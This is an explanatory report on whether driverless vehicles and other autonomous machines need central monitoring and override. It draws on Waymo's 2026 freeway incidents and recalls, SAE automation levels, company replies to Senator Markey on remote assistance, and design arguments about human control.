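# Does greater autonomy in physical systems require stronger central monitoring and override?

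## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Autonomous physical systems are machines that sense their surroundings, choose what to do and then do it, with nobody directing them at that moment. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example, and others include delivery drones, warehouse robots, crewless ships and rockets that land themselves. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, centres its definition on a feedback loop in which the system repeatedly perceives the physical world, models it and acts on it. These machines can hurt people, so engineers, companies and regulators disagree about who should watch them. One side holds that a machine without a driver needs a centre that monitors it and can overrule it. The other side answers that safety mechanisms on board can do much of the monitoring and overruling, and that a central override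 creates dangers of its own.

Recent incidents in California illustrate the issue. Three driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past a police "traffic break" on Highway 280. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car switches on its lights and zigzags slowly across every lane so that traffic bunches up behind it while crews further along clear debris or a crash. Few drivers have learned a rule for this, but most hang back.

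California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working, even after similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other markets.

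The onboard software could have decided what to do at the cones by itself, or it could have stopped the car and referred the decision to a person in an operations centre. That person could also have taken over the steering. The company or the state could have kept all the company's cars off freeways since May. The dispute is about which of these arrangements a driverless machine needs, and most of the terms used in the dispute come from road vehicles.

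### Autonomy and the driving levels

Autonomy here means how far a machine senses, decides and acts without a person directing it at that moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the well-known levels of driving automation, avoids the word. Roboticists once used "autonomous" only for systems that decide independently and self-sufficiently, and looser usage now hides whether a vehicle depends on communication with somebody outside it. On this view, a vehicle that depends on outsiders should be called "cooperative". Under that strict definition, a taxi that needs a control room is not autonomous, and the claim that autonomy requires a control room would be false by definition. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree keeps the question open.

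The SAE levels sort driving features by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination. The levels also depend on who handles the fallback, which is the response when something breaks or the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it can cope with.

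| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding to the road | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
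| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Any road and weather an ordinary driver could manage |

The distinction that matters for this question is between Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 feature, such as one that drives through motorway traffic jams, relies on a person, in the car or elsewhere, to respond when the system requests it. A Level 4 system performs the fallback itself. If a feature occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback, SAE International classifies it as Level 3.

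SAE International insists that its level numbers are labels and do not imply a ranking. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is technically much harder to build. "More autonomy" can therefore mean fewer human roles, a wider range of conditions or longer stretches without help, and one can increase without the others.

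### Limits, safe stops and on-board protection

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as location, speed and weather, in which its designers intend it to work. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, by day, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a freeway feature for slow traffic in fair weather on roads without construction. Level 3 and Level 4 systems have to detect the limits of their domain, and roadworks make this difficult because they can appear overnight on a road the same car handled well the day before.

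When a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not go on, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the chance of a crash but does not eliminate it. Depending on the fault and the road, the vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane, and somebody may have to fetch it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, a paper on how people supervise AI systems, point out that having a car pull over and await instructions relies on the unstated assumption that an observer will notice if something has gone wrong. There may be no such observer once the operator starts using the same car for deliveries with nobody inside.

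A local safety mechanism is a device or program on the machine that keeps it safe without outside help. Examples include automatic emergency braking and a backup power supply that lets a car reach the roadside after the main supply fails. SAE International also describes a last resort called a "failure mitigation strategy", which is a function of the vehicle, not the driving software. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the software has failed too badly to steer it anywhere. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller before the machine crosses a safety limit. None of these mechanisms needs a person to act at the moment of danger. Manheim and Homewood cite fuel injection as an everyday example. The pumps work too fast for human supervision, so engineers define the limits beforehand and the control system enforces them.

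### Help from a distance

Remote assistance means giving advice or permission from a distance to a machine that keeps driving itself. Remote driving means directly controlling steering, speed and braking from a distance. SAE International illustrates assistance with a scene much like the one on Route 101. A Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and signals that it cannot proceed, a person elsewhere supplies a new path, and the vehicle drives it by itself. A remote driver has the authority to overrule the software. Remote driving is therefore highly sensitive to latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. BSI (2023), the British standards body, is more explicit about the boundary in its own vocabulary, which excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from assistance.

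Waymo places its staff on the assistance side of that boundary. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a car that approaches an odd arrangement of cones and sends an agent a query about which lane they close. The agent can view and rewind the live camera feeds, and may answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, propose a path. The software evaluates the reply and may still stop the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) repeats that the system can use or reject whatever the agents send.

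The safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes the label in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He grants that the agents are not full teleoperators but regards them as human drivers "in a very real sense", which would raise questions about their qualifications. Which label fits depends largely on how often the software rejects a proposed path. If it almost never does, the proposal is close to an instruction.

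Assistance is also limited by its definition, because it begins only when the machine encounters something it cannot manage and requests help. If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car does not send a request because it has not detected a problem.

### Seeing and acting

The claim combines central monitoring and override, though either can exist without the other. Central monitoring means collecting data from many machines in one place, where people or software check how the machines are working. It becomes surveillance when it also records identifiable people, or when somebody can use it to watch them. An override is the power to stop, redirect or take over a machine against what it would otherwise do.

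Manheim and Homewood make a related distinction between oversight and control, after finding that regulators and researchers often use the words interchangeably. They start from Cullen and Brennan's 2017 study of company boards, in which control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. In Manheim and Homewood's scheme, control operates before or during an event and aims to prevent failures. Oversight involves reviewing events afterwards or setting policy, to detect failures, repair the damage or give firms a reason to do better next time. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm must therefore lead to some act of control, so watching a taxi roll towards a trench prevents an accident only if someone can stop the taxi.

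Their two terms do not match monitoring and override exactly. A wall of live camera feeds and a monthly review of near misses are both monitoring, but only the live feeds could support an override in time. Still, in practice, monitoring and override can each occur without the other. Waymo says that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, yet they can influence a car once its software sends a request. An investigator who reads the logs after a crash learns a great deal but had no power over the car at the time. California's department used its power six days after the Route 101 incident, based on past events and without needing live monitoring.

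### From advice to a fleet command

Override powers vary widely in strength. The weakest is advice, which is not strictly an override because the machine's software still determines whether it is followed.

Permission is a stronger form of control. In another of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops in front of an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The assistant cannot force the vehicle to do anything, but can keep it stopped by not responding.

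A stop command halts a machine that would otherwise keep going. Sending the command takes little skill, but the machine must be able to find a safe place to stop. Stopping instantly on a fast road could cause the crash the command was meant to prevent. For this reason, SAE International allows a Level 4 system to delay disengaging when a user requests it.

In a takeover, the remote person replaces the machine's decisions with their own. This is remote driving, and it doesn't have to happen at high speed. SAE International gives the example of a remote driver who brings a campus delivery vehicle back to the yard after it has parked itself following a fault.

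The highest level is a command to a whole fleet. Waymo issued one when it restricted freeway driving across its markets. It made another fleet-wide change later in November, when it recalled its taxis over closed freeway lanes and junctions where traffic is directed by hand. Hogan notes that the remedy was a software update and the cars stayed in service. A fleet command ranks highest because of how many machines it reaches, though its content may be no more than "stop" or "avoid this road". That reach also makes errors more serious, because one bad instruction could produce a common-cause failure, in which a single fault or event disables many machines at once.

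### Who is the centre?

"Central" can refer to at least four parties. The owner or operator sends the machines out and is responsible for them. The manufacturer writes the software and can change it later. A traffic authority closes lanes and directs vehicles, and the state grants or withdraws permission to operate. Waymo both runs its taxis and develops their driving system, so the operator and the maker of the software are the same company. A private owner of a driverless car would be separate from the manufacturer, which could alter the car's behaviour overnight.

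Legal authority is also different from a technical channel into the machine. The officers on Highway 280 had the legal authority to hold back traffic, but they exercised it through lights and movement, as they would with any driver. SAE International does not count such signalling as remote driving. In its example, an officer tells drivers over a loudspeaker to ignore a stop sign, and this only creates a condition for the software to sense. The state's ban was an order to a company, which then had to change what its cars did.

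### Three versions of the claim

With these distinctions in hand, the claim breaks up into three versions that different evidence can test.

In its presupposition version, the claim is that any autonomous operation presupposes central monitoring and override. This admits no exceptions, so one good counterexample would defeat it. The counterexample would be a machine that does consequential work for a long time, with a safety record that people accept and nobody able to watch it live or overrule it. Manheim and Homewood concede that some AI systems need neither oversight nor control, but their illustration is a computer game, and a machine with mass and speed must meet a higher standard. Dispatch should not count as an override, because somebody sends out and collects almost every machine, and counting that would make the claim true but uninformative. Level 4 is defined as a design in which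 no user is expected to intervene, but that doesn't establish whether a real fleet gets by without user intervention.

In the growth version of the claim, the need for monitoring and override increases with autonomy. Testing this requires a measure of autonomy, which the level numbers do not provide, and a measure of need. Need could be measured by requests for help per mile or, better, by accidents that only a remote intervention averted, though these are harder to count. The growth version would be less plausible if such figures fell while machines took on wider domains with fewer people, and if better software or on-board protection explained the fall. Waymo expects its cars to need less help as the software improves. But total requests may still rise. For example, a fleet ten times as large, with half as many requests per car, sends five times as many requests. Monitoring and override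 should also be assessed separately, because a fleet might need closer monitoring but weaker powers of command.

The public-authority version holds that the power must lie with a public body, whether a traffic agency or the state, and that a company's own control room is not enough. The modest form requires legal power to order an operator off the road, which California already has. It would be weakened if operators and manufacturers consistently recognised hazards and withdrew their machines before any authority stepped in, or if public orders consistently came too late, rested on mistakes or served purposes other than safety. The more ambitious form requires a way for an agency to stop or redirect the machines directly. It would fail if orders to the operator reached the machines fast enough.

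## Why might autonomous machines need a central watcher?

The case for a central watcher starts from what a machine lacks on its own. Engineers, lawyers and legislators have each argued for parts of this case, which together form five premises and a conclusion.

1. No design foresees every situation that a machine will meet.
2. A machine may fail without detecting that it is failing.
3. Machines that share software can fail together, and only a view of the whole fleet shows it.
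4. Some facts that matter for safety, such as an evacuation or a knot of robotaxis blocking one another, lie beyond what a single machine can sense.
5. Somebody must answer for the machine and be able to withdraw it if it proves defective.

Therefore autonomous machines need a centre that monitors them and can override them, and they need it more as their autonomy grows.

All five premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not necessarily follow. A machine working alone does not always need a centre to supply what it lacks, and a centre that monitors machines may not need the power to override them.

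### Situations nobody foresaw

In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman bases the first premise on machine learning's poor handling of edge cases, which are rare situations unlike the training data. Two robotaxi companies have had trouble with freshly poured concrete because the markings around it did not look enough like the construction zones in their training data. Koopman expects robotaxis to need human help for the rest of this decade and probably the next. Even a car that handles every surprise safely will sometimes do so by stopping, and then somebody has to get it moving again.

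Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, apply the argument more broadly, to "embodied AI" (robots and other AI with a physical body) in power grids, transport and water systems. Designers can prepare such a system for variation they can describe statistically. A crisis in connected infrastructure is different because one failure sets off another, and people may work out the causes only afterwards, if at all. Sharma and Pursiainen think infrastructure will always produce such surprises, however advanced AI becomes. Their argument is conceptual and draws on crisis research, not on trials of machines.

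Some failures, however, are foreseeable. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The agency described this as a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare edge case (Holland & Knight, 2026). Designers can foresee that a car on city streets will encounter ambulances. The remedy for a foreseeable failure is a better car, and a control room that compensates for the failure could even reduce the pressure on designers to fix it.

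Some surprises will remain after all this work, and machines will need a fallback for them, but it need not be central. The car may be able to stop safely by itself, or someone nearby may deal with the problem. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car attempting a U-turn near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that a police officer at the scene scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo and, with the company on the line, got in and drove the car out of the way.

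A remote helper may also respond too late. Koopman estimates that a person asked to step in when a scene is already going wrong might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. Until then, the safeguards have to be on the machine or at the scene.

### Failures the machine does not detect

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happened because the car did not detect that it was time to ask for help. His main example is the 2023 accident that led to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A Cruise car struck a pedestrian, its software misdiagnosed the crash, and the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. The car had alerted the operations centre but did not wait for an answer.

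This premise supports a check that does not rely on the machine's own diagnosis. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* uses "supervisor" for a person who actively monitors the machine, notices trouble unprompted and intervenes. Remote assistance at robotaxi companies is a different job. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for 43 cars. Even with many of those cars parked, that is far too few people to watch every car on the road. A centre that supervised the fleet would need many more staff, or software to do the watching. But software can watch just as well from inside the car, without depending on a radio link, provided that its designers keep it separate enough from the driving software to avoid having the same blind spots.

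People at the centre can also be wrong without noticing. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its software sent a query to confirm whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, recommends that companies treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no risks of its own.

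### Failures that a whole fleet shares

If one car drives past a ramp-closure sign, the sign may have been unusual, but if several cars do so within days, they probably share a defect. The third premise is that nobody can tell which is the case from inside one car.

Waymo's recall of 3,871 taxis in June 2026 supports this. On 11 April one of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway roadworks, and on 19 April there were five more such events. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the six together the next day, according to the recall notice cited in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The committee then suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, where the six events had occurred. The suspension did not cover the San Francisco Bay Area, which had seven similar incidents in May, and on 19 May Waymo stopped all freeway service, according to Roads & Bridges'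 *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The cars later returned to freeways, and the problem recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. The November recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles.

Pooling the data revealed a shared fault, and a fleet-wide restriction contained it, at least while the restriction lasted. None of this required live monitoring, because the committee reviewed past events over days and weeks.

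People outside the operator's control room can also detect a pattern. In Austin, the school district reported Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, which carry cameras to catch drivers who do this. NHTSA's letter described a pattern in the behaviour of driverless vehicles generally, which a company could not have established from its own logs alone. The premise is right that finding a pattern requires many cases, but a regulator or even a school district can collect them.

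The premise also counts against a shared centre, because a single command channel, pool of agents or radio link is as open to common-cause failure as identical software. Sharma and Pursiainen describe how small disruptions spread through tightly connected systems, often passing from one network to the next through electricity and communications. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, for instance, Waymo cars sent requests faster than the company's staff could answer them.

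After that power cut, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, argued that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The permits would be meant to ensure that a company can deal with a large-scale failure, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman wants proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, while Cummings wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for when the main operation fails. Waymo's explanation lends them some support, because the company said it had set its confirmation procedures during early deployment and was now adapting them to its present scale. In October 2026, a London Assembly committee recommended that the city's transport authority should be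 able to issue and withdraw robotaxi permits and cap fleet sizes, as EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports.

These proposals base the stricter requirements on the number of machines, not on how autonomous each one is. Fifty driverless taxis might fall below the threshold while five thousand with the same software would exceed it. If Koopman and Cummings are right, the claim that central oversight must grow with autonomy is partly mistaken, because some of the need for oversight comes from fleet size instead.

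### Facts beyond one machine's view

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. Each car may have had good reason to wait, but to clear the jam, somebody would have to release particular cars before others. That is difficult if the company handles each car as an independent unit and not "as part of a broader system". Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and recovery crews, and a population that has come to depend on automated vehicles. They also want to involve local officials, who in Smith's view are often among the best informed people in the field but have the least power.

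Similarly, during an evacuation, a car's cameras may show smoke but not the order to leave the district or the decision to reserve a road for fire engines.

In many such cases the car needs only the missing information and can handle the rest itself. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that California's 2026 rules let local officials limit access to an area during an emergency by geofencing it, or drawing a boundary around it on a digital map. The cars then find their own way around the area. Waymo responded similarly to the power cut by updating its cars with information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively at dark traffic lights. Sending facts and limits is less demanding than steering the cars remotely, because it tolerates some delay and a car that misses a message can still brake for a pedestrian.

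Information alone is not always enough, though. A compulsory geofence is itself a mild override. In a jam, ten cars with complete information about one another still need an order in which to move. A common rule could set that order, perhaps through messages between the cars, but if the rule fails, somebody has to choose which car goes first. Smith also raises the possibility that the cars in San Francisco rejected their assistants' recommendations. If so, better advice would not have helped, and only a person with the power to override the cars could have moved them.

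### Someone to answer for the machine

"A machine cannot be accountable," Koopman (2026) writes in a set of lecture slides. A person who phones a friend for advice remains responsible for what follows. A robotaxi that requests advice cannot bear that responsibility, and its operator may say that the adviser was not driving either. In January 2024, a remote agent's mistaken instruction led a Waymo car to enter a junction on a red light, and a moped rider with a green light fell. Nobody reported an injury. Koopman thinks it would have been unclear whom to hold responsible if the rider had died.

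He prefers to hold the manufacturer of the driving software responsible whenever the software is engaged, including when it follows bad advice from a remote assistant. He strongly recommends against blaming the assistants, who may have little time and a poor view of the scene. This approach requires logs and a company within reach of the courts, but the law can hold the manufacturer liable even if nobody was watching the car live or could have stopped it.

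Somebody must, however, be able to get defective machines off the road. Recalls and California's freeway ban do this through the company. For many defects, it would be enough to change the cars when they next return to the depot. A faster way to reach the cars is needed when a defect could kill someone tonight, or when the cars are privately owned and never return to the manufacturer.

Among official documents, *Remote Back Seat Operators* comes closest to the view that central oversight must grow with autonomy. It is a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an investigation that the US senator opened in February 2026. It argues that a fully driverless vehicle "demands far more rigorous remote assistance safeguards" than one with a human backup behind the wheel. That comparison is sound, because a safety driver can brake when a remote assistant gives bad advice, and a driverless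 vehicle lacks that protection. But the report asks for stricter rules on the centre, such as qualifications for its staff, and a company could satisfy them without giving the centre any new power over the cars. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), an opinion article, similarly proposes that remote helpers have defined powers, that companies log each use, and that regulators know how quickly those powers can be withdrawn.

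The senator's office also asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without those figures, outsiders cannot check whether the cars need more or less help as they become more capable. The report treats frequent help as a sign that a car is less autonomous than its maker claims, which suggests interventions should become rarer as autonomy grows. Each one might then matter more, because nobody in the car could correct it.

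### Automation and human control as separate dimensions

Much of the debate assumes that greater autonomy means less human control, and that a central override is the way to restore that control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) traces this assumption to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At the lowest level the computer offers no assistance, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. On a single scale like this, a designer can only increase automation by reducing human control. Shneiderman thinks the SAE levels of driving automation repeat the mistake.

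He replaces the line with two axes, one for automation and one for human control. A mousetrap is low on both. Playing the piano involves a lot of human control and little automation. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated with little human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. He usually aims for designs that are high on both. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but its user can tap the screen to focus on a face instead of a bush. In a lift, automatic systems keep the doors shut between floors and prevent the car from falling, passengers choose the floor, and firefighters have an override.

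Shneiderman's design for a pain-relief pump is closer to a robotaxi fleet. The patient squeezes a trigger for more medicine, software chooses a suitable dose, and a built-in lock prevents an overdose. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power failures and reviews the records, but it does not approve each dose. For cars, he imagines regional centres like those for air-traffic control that would manage the flow of thousands of vehicles, track near misses and adjust road speeds to the weather.

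If automation and human control are separate dimensions, designers can add automation without reducing human control. A machine's autonomy alone also doesn't determine how much human control it should have. That depends on how well people understand the task, how much time there is and how serious a mistake would be. Shneiderman warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor and was missing from the pilots' manual. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that an interlock would have prevented.

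Some trade-off remains, because at the instant of braking either the software or a person must have the last word. High human control and high automation can coexist mainly because people can exercise control at other times, by choosing the destination, setting limits beforehand or reviewing what happened. Sharma and Pursiainen divide the work similarly. They would let machines act alone where a power grid needs balancing within milliseconds, have people supervise routine operation, require human approval for high-consequence decisions, and leave goals and limits in a crisis to people in command. Shneiderman also admits that objective measures of automation and control do not yet exist, so his diagram can show that a combination is possible but not how much control is enough. In his best examples, the user is present. A passenger who presses a lift button has control without any central oversight,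 so "high human control" is a weaker argument for central control than it first appears.

### Which version of the claim survives

Autonomous machines meet surprises and can fail without detecting it, so they need a fallback and an independent check, but either can be on board. The stronger case for a centre comes from defects that many cars share and facts that no single car can sense. These justify pooling data, sending information and limits to the machines, and being able to restrict a whole fleet. Fast commands from outside are needed only for jams that the cars cannot resolve and defects too dangerous to leave until the next depot visit. Someone must also be answerable, which justifies a legal power over the company.

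This argument does not establish the presupposition version. Even if all five premises are true, a single machine, or a small fleet doing a well-understood job, could still run safely with nobody watching it live. The argument does support an altered growth version, in which the need for central monitoring grows with the number of machines that share software and with the public's dependence on them, and only indirectly with each machine's autonomy. It most strengthens the modest public-authority version, because California stepped in after Waymo's own recall had failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes.

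## How does remote oversight of a vehicle fleet work?

Companies that run driverless vehicles in the United States already have operations centres, where staff mainly answer questions that the vehicles send. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Senator Markey's investigation of seven companies: Aurora, which automates trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on passenger vehicles. The senator's office published their replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The replies are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check little in them.

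### One request, step by step

In an example from Motional, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a passenger pick-up and drop-off point. The software detects that it is uncertain how to proceed, stops the car safely and sends a request for remote help, with information about the scene and a proposed plan. Waymo's software may also send a request as an extra check when it could confidently go ahead, and it continues to make driving decisions while it waits.

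The request then goes to a pool of agents. Waymo's system matches it with an available agent certified for that type of question. Questions range from whether a car is clean to how the car should get around an obstacle. Tesla's agents also work from a queue and cannot connect to a car whenever they like.

Once connected, the agent looks at the scene. Zoox's tool shows its staff what the car's sensors detect, including sound, and the software's next planned move. An agent at Motional can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area.

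The remote agent's answer goes back to the car, where the software checks it against current sensor data. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo cites a video in which its car holds back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter, and the agent then returns to the pool. If remote advice does not solve the problem, Motional leaves the car in its minimal risk condition and may send someone to it.

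Waymo told the senator that its software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before the agent answers, perhaps because a parked van has moved or the vehicle has gotten a closer view.

All seven companies said that their software would reject dangerous advice. This is believable for some mistakes, as with the cyclist, whom the sensors detect whatever the agent suggests. The check is much weaker when the agent is asked about something the software could not determine, because the software may have no evidence against a wrong answer, as with the school bus in Austin.

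### Who may advise and who may drive

The companies give their remote staff different powers. The table combines the companies' descriptions of these powers with the latencies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
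| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, direct it to move or stop | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, and as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Give advice and suggest paths | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

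Tesla is the only one of the seven that allows remote driving. Its agents can nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. They may take direct control only if everything else has failed and the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Tesla says this lets it move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or an employee to reach it.

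Tesla's letter adds that the driving software has to grant this access. That condition protects the car from a careless agent or an intruder, but it also makes the access less useful as an override, because software that has failed in a way it cannot detect may also fail to hand over control.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. It is the closest thing to remote driving that Waymo describes, and it exists because a car stopped on a freeway is a hazard that remote advice alone may not remove.

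In 2025 Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme. The auditors examined whether the agents' work counted as assistance or as driving, and confirmed that Waymo's practice followed an industry code. The audit answers part of Koopman's objection to the label "assistance", but it does not show how often the software rejects what the agents propose.

The companies also disagree about who is qualified to advise a car. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence. The other six companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get one because of a disability. The senator's office considers a US licence a basic safety requirement. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents on local road rules, retrains all agents every six months and leaves collisions and other complex events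 to a team in the United States. A licence test covers road rules but not how to judge a scene through a car's cameras, so agents seem to need preparation in both.

None of these arrangements has a person routinely watching one car to catch its mistakes. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. Some centres do monitor the workload of the whole system. Zoox tracks how busy its staff are and can call in more of them or put fewer robotaxis on the road. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that it had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. Such an alert can reveal a district-wide problem without anyone watching a particular car.

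### How far a car travels during a delay

The senator asked how long it takes a person to start responding after a vehicle sends a request, and how long the vehicle then takes to act on the person's input. The latencies in the table cover only the signal's one-way travel time. Waymo noted this distinction in its reply and said only that the full exchange takes a "matter of seconds".

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres every second. Waymo's median latency for its overseas centres is 250 milliseconds, so the car would travel 3.4 metres before the agent sees the picture. A command would take a similar time to travel back. Assuming the agent takes one second to react, the car would cover about 20 metres between the event and the response. During a five-second exchange, it would cover 67 metres.

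The same arithmetic explains Tesla's speed limits. With the same assumed delays, a car at 10 mph would travel 6.7 metres before it responded, and a car at 2 mph would travel 1.3 metres. Tesla gave no latency figure, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with the company's actual delays.

The senator's office argues that every millisecond matters when a car suddenly meets danger. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard has set a comparable threshold for remote assistance. Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas than domestically, which the office treats as a reason to keep the work in the United States.

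This argument is strong for remote driving but weaker for advice, because a car at 30 mph travels only 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, while the agent takes seconds to think. An agent in Arizona would also be too late to prevent a collision. Waymo writes that requests are not meant to help with real-time collision avoidance, which the car has to manage by itself.

Average latencies can also obscure long delays. May Mobility has one of the lowest typical latencies, but its worst case is several times as long. Motional's signals take almost four times as long to reach the agent as to return, probably because the car sends video and the agent sends only a short instruction. The agent may therefore be looking at outdated video even when the reply travels quickly.

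Several companies say their vehicles will pull over if they cannot reach a remote agent in time. The senator's office reads this as an admission that the cars depend on remote help. The design does show that a car may need help to continue its journey, but also that the companies expect it to be able to stop without help. As the office points out, this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop by itself.

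Waymo handles crashes separately. An alert should reach an agent about 100 milliseconds after the car detects a collision, and the agent confirms whether one has happened. The car pulls over with or without that confirmation. Pulling over makes sense if the car is blocking a lane, but it was the wrong response in the Cruise accident.

### What the companies will not say

The senator asked how often vehicles request human input and in what proportion of cases that input changes the vehicle's plan. None of the seven companies disclosed either figure. Waymo wrote that the data would give competitors insight into its engineering progress. May Mobility argued that the numbers would mean little because its rate changes so quickly and companies count so differently. Aurora said only that the frequency "varies".

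May Mobility's argument has some merit. A raw count of requests would make a cautious system that sends a query about every misplaced cone look worse than a reckless one that drives on. Waymo's count would also include requests that its software later resolves alone. But the senator's second question largely avoids these problems, because it covers only human input that changed what the vehicle was going to do. Regulators could define that measure once and require every company to report it.

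Help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now makes up about 6%, which the company credits to better lane changing and avoidance. This is evidence that on-board software can take over work that people used to do remotely. The figures don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen, because they give only one category's share. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen "materially" but doesn't give a number.

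The senator has since asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance and is drafting legislation on it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Until someone obtains the figures, outsiders have to estimate them from staffing levels.

### How many vehicles per agent

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles per agent in February 2026 is only a rough guide to the agents' workload. The 70 agents on duty included the team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 were free for ordinary requests. The 3,000 vehicles included any that were charging or parked.

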